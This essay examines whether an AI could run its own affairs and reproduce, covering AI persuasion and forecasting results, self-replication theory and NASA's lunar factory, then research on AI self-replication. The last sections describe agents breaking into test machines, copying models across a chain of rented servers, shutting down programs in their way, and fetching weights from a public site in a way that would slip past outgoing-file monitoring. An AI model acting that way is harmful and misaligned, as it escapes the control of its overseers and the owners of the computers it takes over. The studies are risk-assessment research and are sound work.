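Suppose that one party has a 60 per cent chance of winning an election. A perfect forecaster says 60 per cent, and someone who knows nothing says 50. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. On average the perfect forecaster will score 0.24 and the ignorant one 0.25, so no amount of intelligence would make a forecaster much better than the ignorant one here.

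The essay names two such areas. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting elections and other political events, least of all when those people work in teams and have some basic software to help them. They make the same prediction about talking people into doing something against their own self-interest. They stress self-interest because earlier tests of AI persuasion asked people only for an opinion, or for a small sacrifice such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway.

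### Persuasion against champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a human or an AI, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

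The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control chat, and the AI moved it another 4.6 points. The AI's lead was 8.2 points over ordinary members of the public and 5.6 over the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

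In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which may have been chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI normally answered in under a second with 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it lost its lead and tied with the coached group. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false.

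This result fits Deutsch's view closely. The machine's advantage seems to have been how fast it could produce material, and without that speed it was no better than a well-prepared human. But people who encounter such a machine outside an experiment will usually encounter it at full speed. A response to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly similarly calls volume "a risk all its own". For example, software can unfairly reject all the good applicants for a job at once, whereas employers used to reject them one at a time.

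The remaining experiments used professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI changed opinions by 5.9 points more than they did. In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

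These experiments don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as worded, because none of them talked people into doing something harmful to themselves. Three measured opinions, and the other asked for at most £1 for a well-known charity, which is the sort of test Narayanan and Kapoor had already called uninformative. But the results do count against the reason behind the prediction, at least for persuasion by text. If the canvassers had been close to the limit of what a persuader can achieve, the AI couldn't have tripled their effect.

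People may be more persuasive face to face, or with someone who already trusts them. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in the opinion experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading is reassuring about elections, but less so about passwords, because a person persuaded to reveal a password may do so before the effect fades.

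### Forecasting and the Metaculus Cup

The evidence on forecasting comes closer to the essay's wording. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models, and projected that the models would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, and humans third and fourth. The questions covered a wide range of events, such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict building data centres. In July an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute had suggested that AI systems were level with superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on a changing set of questions.

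These systems are mostly ordinary language models with scaffolding that takes them through a long research process. Here too, the advantage is mostly speed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it put the chance at 7 per cent. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the companies that build such systems, describes an AI doing research in half an hour that would take the author a week. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. The author thinks AI generally has worse judgement than people but needs it less because it can look so much up.

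A first place is not quite enough to show that AI can "meaningfully outperform" trained forecasters, because the ranking doesn't show how large the gap was, many of the questions weren't geopolitical, and the contest was open rather than a match against an organised team. The same author describes the recent tournaments as "more like exhibition results". Parity with superforecasters is even what Narayanan and Kapoor's ceiling implies, since machines would catch up and then stop. Their prediction hasn't failed so far, though it looks less safe than it did in April 2025. It will have failed if AI systems pull clearly ahead of teams over several seasons.

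There is some reason to doubt that anyone knows how high ability can go. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away, so the regular forecasters' limit was not the limit of what is possible.

AI systems seem to be weaker at conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse at these about a year earlier, and that experts still rate them below the top superforecasters. This is a serious weakness for a machine that has to run its own affairs, because planning consists largely of forecasting what would happen after each possible action and comparing the results.

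### Unfamiliar problems

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about elections and policy, so their success in those areas might depend heavily on what people have already written. The ARC Prize Foundation designed its test *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) to avoid this. Its game-like environments come with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People who had never seen the games could solve all of them. In March 2026 every leading AI system scored below 1 per cent.

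That figure makes the systems look slightly worse than they were. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with the second-best of ten human first-timers, and that the test squares the ratio. An AI that finishes a level in 100 actions gets only 1 per cent for it if the person took 10.

Scores then rose very quickly. In ARC Prize's own set-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent for a newer OpenAI model, using what it calls the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test, and this one lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep.

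ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra with a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, and it scored 99.9 per cent. The two results come from different tests of the same model, so the difference between them should not be read as progress. It is also wrong to compare the 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, a mistake that The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits the site made in its launch coverage. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none, so the software around the model accounts for much of the result.

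The Standard figures are therefore the better measure of how much the model itself has improved. The higher score is also relevant here because the scenario concerns whole systems, including their scaffolding. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

It is less clear whether this ability extends to unfamiliar kinds of problems. Companies have known the format of ARC-AGI-3 since its release and could train their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on these games than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

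FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on Tier 4, the hardest level, as 98 per cent, which is the company's own figure. Most professional mathematicians would struggle with these problems, so the model is well above the ordinary expert on this kind of work.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against reading too much into such scores. GPT-4 reportedly came in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but the exam mainly tests the recall and application of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, so a high score is weak evidence that a model could practise law. They think tasks that are easier to mark tend to be less like professional work. A FrontierMath problem, for example, has a known answer, and somebody else has already decided that it is worth solving.

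François Chollet, a computer scientist and co-founder of ARC Prize, makes the most direct complaint about reliability. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes him as saying that AI "cannot operate without supervision" and can't yet do any job from 2022 from start to finish, even a translator's. A system can do most of a job superbly and still need someone to catch an occasional disastrous mistake. In the scenario, the machine has to pay its bills and repair its own faults for months with nobody there to catch such mistakes.

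## What a machine needs in order to reproduce itself

For the scenario, a machine that can run its own affairs for months without supervision must also make more machines like itself. People have long doubted that any machine could do this. In the classic example, from Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790), a watch doesn't make other watches or replace its own broken wheel, whereas trees produce other trees and heal their own wounds. Kant concluded that a living thing is more than a machine. He thought it absurd to hope that another Newton would explain a blade of grass by natural laws with no intention behind them, but he also thought it presumptuous to claim that no such explanation could exist.

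Kant was right that a watch cannot produce other watches, but watchmakers weren't trying to build watches that could, so the example is weak evidence about what a machine designed to reproduce could do.

### The plan that seems to need a plan

A stronger reason to think that no designer could succeed is that a machine seems to need a full plan of itself to build a copy. The plan is part of the machine, so it has to include a plan of the plan, and so on forever. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, lists this among several traditional objections. Another is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, since an assembly line can make cars but no number of cars can make an assembly line. People also commonly object that the machine would have to comprehend itself, and that a part cannot comprehend the whole.

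John von Neumann found a way round the endless plans in the 1940s. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book-length survey of the field, describe his machine as having four parts:

- A is a constructor. Given the description of a machine and a supply of parts, it builds that machine.
- B is a copier. Given a description, it makes a second one exactly like it, without carrying out any of the instructions.
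- C is a controller, which switches the other two on and off.
- f(A + B + C) is a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The machine then reproduces as follows:

1. The controller starts the copier, which makes a second copy of the description.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
3. The controller attaches the second description to the new machine, which can now do all this again.

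The process starts with one (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C) and ends with two. The description covers only A, B and C, and the copier duplicates it for the new machine. It therefore doesn't need to include a description of itself, which would need to include another, and so on without end.

A self-reproducing machine can carry plans for building all its parts, including a copier that duplicates the plans. A restaurant that wants to open a branch could do the same. Its binder of plans explains how to build the kitchen, the dining room and the office, including the office photocopier. The binder doesn't need a chapter on how to write the binder, because someone can photocopy it, and copying doesn't require understanding the plans.

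Biologists later found the same arrangement in living cells. Freitas and Merkle point out that ribosomes act as the constructor, building proteins from genetic instructions. Enzymes called DNA polymerases act as the copier, duplicating the DNA regardless of what it codes for. So cells, including those in Kant's blade of grass, reproduce by using their DNA twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy.

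A machine may not need a stored description of itself to reproduce. NASA describes a scheme by Richard Laing (1976) in which the machine first builds a small analyser. The analyser moves over the machine and identifies each component, without ever having to process the whole machine at once. It transmits the results to the machine, which uses them to build a duplicate.

Von Neumann first imagined his machine floating in a sea of spare parts. It would pick up a part, check whether it was the right one, and throw it back if it wasn't. It was hard to prove anything about such a machine, so on the advice of the mathematician Stan Ulam he moved it to an endless checkerboard. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its present state and those of its four neighbours. On this board he designed a pattern with a memory and an arm. The arm reaches into blank squares and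 changes them into the states specified in the memory, which can include all the states that make up another such pattern. By one estimate, the pattern needs at least about 100,000 squares.

This proves that a self-reproducing machine is logically possible. It proves much less about engineering, because the board has no ore to refine and nothing that wears out. Even moving an object means deleting it in one place and creating it again in another.

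### The threshold of complexity

Besides reproduction, von Neumann considered whether machines can only make things simpler than themselves. A press that stamps out spoons has to contain the shape of the spoon as well as a motor and a frame, so the press is more complicated than the spoon. If all machines were like this, each generation would be simpler than the one before it, and the line would soon end in objects that can't make anything. He thought machines were limited in this way only below a certain threshold of complexity.

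Above the threshold, a machine can build whatever someone describes to it, so its products can be more complicated than it is. Suppose somebody adds the plans for another device, D, to the machine's description. The machine (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C + D) will then produce (A + B + C + D) + f(A + B + C + D). The offspring has a device that its parent lacked, and will pass it on. D might be a better motor, or a useful product such as a pump, in which case the machine is also a factory. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early designs, calls this a "maker-replicator". D might also come from a copying mistake. If the mistake helps, the machine's descendants will inherit it, and natural selection can begin.

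Von Neumann's threshold was for machines that can evolve. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that he considered self-replication alone trivial, since crystals replicate without ever becoming more complex. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, credits Christopher Langton with showing that a machine can reproduce itself without being able to build everything.

This makes reproduction in the scenario easier to achieve but less impressive. A machine that could only make exact copies of itself would be like a crystal, which repeats its own structure as it grows. The machine described in the warnings can also make other things and improve its own design, so it has to be above the threshold.

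### Crystals, viruses and printers

The distinction between copying and self-replication sounds clear enough, but it is worth trying on some awkward cases.

A page supplies only the pattern for its photocopies, and the photocopier does the rest. This is copying rather than self-reproduction, however many copies someone makes.

Fire is a harder case. A burning house can set fire to the house next door, which can set fire to another, so fire self-replicates if any new fire counts as another instance of the old one. But the new fire inherits nothing in particular from the old one. A candle lit from a forest fire has an ordinary candle flame, because the wax and the wick determine what the flame is like.

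A crystal passes on a little more. In a suitable solution, molecules attach to it in the arrangement it already has, and if it breaks, both pieces can keep growing. But the arrangement is just one small pattern repeated, so later generations have almost nothing to improve.

The geneticist Lionel Penrose built blocks in the 1950s that do something similar. Shaking a tray of loose blocks leaves them loose. If the tray also contains two blocks already hooked together, shaking it makes other blocks hook together too. A pair can be hooked in two ways, and the new pairs are hooked the same way as the original. This is real inheritance, but it passes on only a single yes-or-no fact, and the blocks can't do anything until a person shakes the tray.

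A virus carries far more information and still can't reproduce by itself. The kind that attacks bacteria injects its DNA into a cell, and the cell's machinery builds new viruses until the cell bursts. It seems fair to say that a virus self-replicates, but only inside a living cell. A strict reading would count the cell as "other machinery", making the virus no more a self-replicator than the page is. That seems wrong, because the virus gets itself into the cell and starts the process, while a page isn't copied unless somebody picks it up.

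Some 3D printers can print most of their own plastic parts, but their owners still buy the motors and circuit boards and put everything together. The printer therefore doesn't reproduce itself, because the plastic parts it makes can't print anything on their own.

It is hard to judge whether a machine has reproduced itself, because its surroundings always supply part of what it needs. NASA gives an extreme example, in which a working industrial robot stands at the head of a row of robots that are complete except for one fuse each. The first robot picks up a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts working and can do the same for the next. There are now two working robots instead of one, but few people would find this impressive. The opposite extreme is an imaginary machine that could build its replica from a hot cloud of random atoms.

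People are somewhere in between. NASA estimates that it would take about 10^28 bits to describe a random collection of atoms with the mass of a human body, while human chromosomes hold only about 10^10. The difference has to come from the resource-rich planet people live on. So whether a machine can reproduce depends on where it is and what it can find there. The robot with the fuse, for example, can replicate only when it is near the conveyor belt.

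### Closure

Engineers measure this dependence by closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a replicating system can supply for itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a paper based on the NASA study, consider matter, energy and information separately. A factory might smelt all its own metal but rely on an outside power station, or have its own solar panels but rely on people to control its robots. A fully closed factory can still take in sunlight and ore, provided that it collects them itself. Replicating without any outside input would break the laws of thermodynamics.

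To reproduce itself, a factory must be able to make every one of its parts, and make enough of each quickly enough. If it needs 5,000 bearings and can make only ten a year, it will take five centuries to copy itself.

The obvious worry is that the list of parts will never end. To make a bearing, the factory needs a grinding machine, which has parts of its own, and those parts may need other machines. Freitas and Zachary give a simple condition for when the list stops. Suppose that making each part requires, on average, m new parts that weren't already on the list. A list that starts with n parts then grows to

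n × (1 + m + m² + m³ + ...) = n / (1 − m), as long as m is less than 1

If a factory starts with 10,000 parts and m is 0.5, the full list has 20,000. If m is 0.9, it has 100,000. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends and full closure is impossible. Designers can keep m low by reusing parts, such as putting the same motor in twenty different machines even if a special motor would suit each of them better. This is one reason to expect a self-replicating factory to be worse at making any particular thing than a factory that makes only that thing.

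### NASA's lunar factory

In June 1979 a group of NASA advisers considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. Freitas and Merkle report the group's estimate that, starting with a payload of 100 tons, an ordinary factory would take 6,000 years, while one that first made more factories would take less than 20.

The following year, NASA paid for a summer study of advanced automation. Its leaders informally decided to avoid the controversial subject of full self-replication, but Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, joined the discussions in the third week and insisted that someone study it. Four participants formed a separate team, and their work dominated the final report.

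One proposal was to land a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. Paving robots would melt the soil into slabs of basalt for a floor about 120 metres across. Mining robots would dig up more soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which would extract the useful elements. Other machines would cast and cut parts, robots would assemble them, and a roof of solar cells would supply the power. A central computer would run everything. After a year of setting up, the seed would produce its own weight in new machinery every year.

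The team assumed the one-year figure as a trial value and used it to estimate the seed's weight and power needs. Freitas and Zachary call the numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle.

The paper's figure of about a million tons a year after ten years assumes that all the existing factories work together on the next one. Two factories finish another in half a year, three finish the next in a third of a year, and so on. By the end of the decade, more than 12,000 factories would have to complete a new one about every 43 minutes, and it seems optimistic to expect them to coordinate that well. If each factory instead took a year to build one more, there would be 512 after ten years (including the year of setting up). They would produce about 51,000 tons a year, which is still remarkable for something that started with 100 tons.

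Freitas and Zachary also calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process. A design that uses only 18 chemical elements needs 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of new machinery. A design with the same mixture of 84 elements as American industry uses needs nearly 3,000 kilograms. In each case, the factory could supply more than 90 per cent of its own material from between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil. Almost all the digging is for the remaining few per cent, because some elements are very rare on the Moon. Freitas and Zachary concluded that it may be cheaper for the factory to supply only 90 or 95 per cent of its material and to send the rest from Earth.

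Nobody tried to build the factory. The team had suggested starting with a computer and some robot arms that would assemble another computer and more arms from ready-made sections, then moving on to smaller and smaller parts. But NASA's leadership changed with the presidency in 1981, and the new leaders didn't fund the plan, so even the easiest stage was never tested.

### The last four tonnes

Engineers call the parts that a nearly closed system has to import "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that people need but their bodies can't make. Studies before 1981 estimated that some kinds of space factory could achieve 90 to 96 per cent closure. A factory with 96 per cent closure is not necessarily 96 per cent of the way to reproducing without people.

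Suppose a factory weighs 100 tonnes and can make 96 tonnes of each copy of itself, so the other 4 tonnes must be imported. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024. The 1,023 copies weigh 102,300 tonnes altogether but need only 4,092 tonnes of imports. For factories on the Moon, this degree of closure would cut the freight sent by rocket to a twenty-fifth of what shipping whole factories would require, which would save a great deal of money.

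Partial closure is much less useful to a factory trying to manage without people. The imports double whenever the number of factories doubles. If the supplier can send only 40 tonnes a year, the factories can build at most ten more each year, however many already exist, so their number cannot keep doubling. The supplier could also stop sending anything. Raising closure to 99 per cent cuts the imports for ten doublings to 1,023 tonnes, but this postpones the problem by only two doublings.

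A replicating factory's dependence on outside suppliers is not a complete safeguard. A small cargo ship can carry 4,092 tonnes, and someone could buy the parts before anybody realised what they were for. Suppliers would also have to be willing to refuse a sale, and they may not want to lose a factory that buys a lot from them.

Microchips usually top the list of vitamin parts. In Freitas and Merkle's survey, the engineer George Friedman explains that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of chips. Making chips would raise m in the formula, because a seed factory would have to carry all that equipment and be able to reproduce it. Chip-making also requires extremely pure chemicals and extremely clean rooms, which the rest of the factory does not need.

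Freitas and Merkle accept this for large machines but not for microscopic ones. They cite Eric Drexler's design for a robot arm made of about four million atoms and only about 50 parts. The arm would place a million atoms a second, so it could handle its own mass of material in about four seconds. It exists only as a design so far, but if such arms were built, making chips would no longer require a huge factory.

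Another option is to use simpler chips. A factory could perhaps run its furnaces and conveyor belts with decades-old computer technology. But the machine in this scenario also has to be smarter than humans, and today's AI models run on the most advanced chips available. A replicator with primitive chips might therefore be able to reproduce but lack the intelligence that makes this scenario worrying.

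In the same book, Freitas and Merkle overlooked this difficulty when they predicted that useful replicators would probably arrive long before artificial intelligence. They based the prediction on the information needed for each. The simplest software that copies itself takes fewer than 1,000 bits, and they put even the most complicated replicators at no more than about 10^12, whereas many estimates for the human brain were higher. More than twenty years later, AI systems win forecasting tournaments and solve very hard mathematics problems, but no factory can copy itself. The length of a replicator's description is no longer much of an obstacle, since 10^12 bits fit on a cheap disk, and getting materials such as gallium is much harder.

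### Robots that build robots

Robots have long helped make other robots. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a factory in which industrial robots would make other industrial robots. According to Freitas and Zachary, the company planned to have only 100 supervisory staff there in the first year, and hoped to expand partly with robots the factory had made.

The robot industry is now much larger but still depends heavily on people. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 570,000 robot arms and 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Robot arms already help make other robots, but Denain and Rivière think manufacturers would still need about 40,000 construction workers to build the factories for ten million humanoids a year, and then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.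 Agility Robotics, an American company, plans to employ 500 people in a factory with a target of 10,000 humanoids a year.

According to Denain and Rivière, the scarcest components of humanoid robots are precision reducers, the gears between a fast motor and a slow, strong joint. The world's entire supply of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they need accuracy in micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms, so Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to catch up with demand. They deliberately leave out the effect of robots building more robots, which they expect to become crucial only after manufacturers have put a large number of capable robots to work.

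In factories where robots build robots, the robots do only part of the assembly. People do the rest, and other companies supply the gears, motors and chips. The NASA team listed nine milestones on the way to a factory that could reproduce on any planet. The first is a system that can duplicate itself when someone supplies all the parts and subassemblies, and the fourth is a system that works from raw materials. A robot factory with no human workers would reach only the first milestone if it kept buying its components.

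The machine might not have to wait for robots before it starts reproducing. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill divide the growth of an AI-run industry into three phases. AI directs human workers in the first, autonomous replicators arrive in the second, and manufacturing with atomic precision follows in the third. This order makes sense, since billions of people can already do skilled manual work and will follow sensible instructions for pay. But the machine has closure only from the second phase, because until then it relies on people who can refuse to work.

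### An economy that already reproduces

The world's industry, taken as a whole, is the one system that makes all its own parts, including chips. Friedman cites American factories as proof that full closure is possible. They make useful products, and they must also be able to make more factories, or "where else did they come from?" Butler's imaginary author made much the same point about thimbles and steam engines.

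Friedman's example, American industry, is now too small because it depends on other countries for some of its most advanced chips and for the machines that print them. The smallest group of factories that could make everything it needs may be spread over several continents. Freitas and Zachary say that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. The size matters because a 100-ton system could start almost anywhere, while one the size of world industry would be difficult to set up unnoticed.

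Some companies have come close to closure for particular products. From 1918 Henry Ford built a complex on the River Rouge, near Detroit, which made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines out of materials from Ford's own mines, forests and plantations. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100 per cent closure in making cars. To reproduce itself, however, River Rouge would also have had to make blast furnaces, presses and railway engines, and then assemble another River Rouge.

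The larger problem is that all these examples rely on people. Critics have objected that an industrial economy proves nothing about machines, because it would soon stop if its workers had no children. Freitas and Merkle give two replies. The first is that medicine might abolish ageing, so the same workers could keep working indefinitely, but the economy would still depend on human workers. The second is that an economy that makes all of its own structure counts as self-replicating, whether people or computers control it.

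That is a reasonable way to use the word, and it shows that no law of nature prevents a large set of machines from producing every machine in the set. But the scenario is about reproduction with no human help, and in today's economy people supply most of the control. Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses, which need no one to direct them, as evidence that machines could supply it themselves. A virus, however, only has to control the copying of a small file, while machines running an economy would also have to detect when a furnace sounds wrong and decide what to do with a delivery of wet sand.

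Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast the economy could reproduce if machines took over that work. He uses government tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others, and von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such a system can grow. He finds that the economy could double in about a year, or somewhat under two years with construction delays included. This estimate rests on much better evidence than the NASA team's trial value because the tables record what real factories use.

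Binder also finds that chips and robots would be such a small share of output that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly slow the growth. This is consistent with what Friedman says about chips, because Binder starts with an economy that already has chip factories, while Friedman was thinking of a seed that would have to bring one along. A part that makes up a tiny share of the cost can still stop the whole process if it is missing.

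Binder's calculation assumes that machines can do the work. He argues separately that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that remote-controlled machines have done skilled physical work for decades. That seems plausible for tasks that need only a camera and a simple gripper, but less certain for repairs in a cramped space behind a machine that nobody designed for robots to reach.

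In the more modest version of the scenario, the machine only copies itself onto rented computers. It does not first need its own mines, chip factories and power stations, because it can rely on the people who already run them. The human economy would supply computers that are already assembled and running.

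## Whether today's AI systems can replicate themselves

Worms, which are programs that spread from one computer to another by themselves, have existed for decades. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* recalls one that Robert Tappan Morris released in 1988, which quickly caused trouble across the internet. An ordinary worm is a small file that follows a fixed method, so it can't spread to computers where that method fails. An AI agent could work out a new method for each computer it reached, but it would have to bring a much larger file or find a way to do without one.

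### The parts of the job

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) divided autonomous replication into four parts and built a set of tests, RepliBench, to measure them.

1. Obtaining resources. The agent needs computers to run on, and usually money or an account to pay for them.

2. Obtaining the weights. This is easy if the developer has posted them online, since the agent can download them like anyone else. It is much harder if they sit on a company's guarded servers. An agent built on such a model sends text to the servers and gets text back, but never handles the file.

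3. Starting a working copy. The agent has to move the file, install the software that runs it and connect the scaffolding. Most of the difficulty is familiar to anyone who has installed complicated software, such as a missing component or a full disk.

4. Keeping the copy running. Somebody has to pay the bills and fix the faults for weeks or months, while other people may be trying to shut the copy down.

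An ordinary computer worm completes the second and third parts in a moment, because its file is tiny and its target computers can run it unmodified.

### Copying to a machine that is already open

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai announced in 2024 that AI systems could already copy themselves. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 32 systems, each combining a different model with the same scaffolding. The researchers told each system to replicate itself but not how, and gave it ten attempts. An attempt succeeded if a copy of both the model and the scaffolding ran on the target machine independently of the original and answered messages.

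Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The smallest of these had 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), small enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10 per cent of attempts at that size to 70 per cent at 123 billion. In most cases, the system investigated what it consisted of, wrote a plan and revised it when something went wrong. Some systems also shut down other programs that were in the way.

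OpenAI and Google had recently tested stronger models and concluded that the models could do only a few of the steps needed for self-replication. Pan and colleagues complain that neither company published enough detail about its scaffolding for others to repeat the tests. The complaint is reasonable, given how much scaffolding changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

The main weakness of the Fudan experiment is its task, which was to make a copy on a device that the system "has access to". The weights were also already available, because the group mainly chose models that anyone can download. So the experiment is mostly evidence about the third part of the job. That evidence is good, and it surprised people who thought language models could not complete a long technical task. But a system that can copy itself to an open computer when asked would need further abilities to find its own computers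 and stay on them.

RepliBench tested more of the steps in self-replication, though separately, through 86 tasks in 20 groups. According to AISI, leading models did consistently well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out, but struggled to get copies onto the computers and to keep their access. In one of the harder tasks, an agent had to put a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy then had to do the same.

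The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups. The score was lenient because it measured the chance that at least one of ten attempts would work. A model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time would score just over 50 per cent. This leniency may be appropriate because a replicator could try many times, but in real life failed attempts might alert someone.

AISI also avoided claiming that a model which passed every part could do the whole job. An agent with an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each of the four parts would pass all four only about 41 per cent of the time. The institute later reported that success on its replication tests had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent. That is a very large increase, but it only shows improvement on tests of this kind.

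### The whole sequence

The research organisation Palisade combined the parts and added a break-in. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave agents a single instruction to get into another computer on a test network and set up a complete, running AI system there, then gave them no further help.

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts, or about 6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36, or 81 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in none of its 47 attempts, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36.

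These results came from targets that the researchers had deliberately made weak, with a single easy flaw in each and no defences. The Claude and GPT models also had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of copying themselves. That isn't self-replication by the definition used here. The new system was also much worse at the task than the one that had set it up. The version of Qwen that Claude installed succeeded in only 9 of its own 47 attempts.

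Those nine successes, however, were real self-replication, since Qwen was copying Qwen. A smaller, newer version with 27 billion parameters did better, succeeding in 16 of 48 attempts on a single data-centre chip. The researchers then started this smaller model on a rented machine in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the copy in Finland made one in India. The targets had different flaws, and the original instruction did not mention the later targets. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was working when the researchers ended the experiment.

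This is full self-replication, but it is still not autonomous replication. The researchers had rented all four machines, which had the expensive chips the model needs, and had arranged for each copy to find the next target. Nobody was trying to remove the copies, and the copies didn't have to pay for anything.

At least with such weak targets, finding the model's files was harder than breaking in. The larger Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of its attempts, but in more than half of those successful break-ins, the helper agent it started to do the copying never found the files. In some other runs, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent noticed that the Qwen weights were on a public website and, without being prompted to, downloaded them from there instead of sending them from the first machine. Monitoring the first machine for very large outgoing files would not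 have detected this.

Such a population could grow even with a success rate well below 100 per cent. If each copy makes n attempts before someone removes it, and each attempt works with probability p, it will leave n × p new copies on average. The population will grow if that number is more than 1. At the smaller Qwen's rate of one in three, four attempts per copy are enough. At 6 per cent, which Air and colleagues measured for the larger Qwen at the third machine in a chain, it takes 17. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the overall success rate in a study of an AI worm at about 37 per cent, which he calls high enough to be concerning but still poor. By this formula, that worm would need three attempts per copy. Defenders can prevent growth without blocking every attempt if they find and remove copies fast enough to keep n × p below 1.

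### Too large to fit

Few computers have a data-centre chip, and the owners of those that do tend to look after them. Far more are cheap devices that nobody looks after. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a report on whether AI could spread through those devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the experiments in detail.

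Researchers tested whether small models could get a model running on unfamiliar equipment. Qwen3.5-9B, with nine billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, from Apple computers to specialised AI chips. The team also ran a Google model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, on unbranded television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory to hold the model, so they split it across 15. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds.

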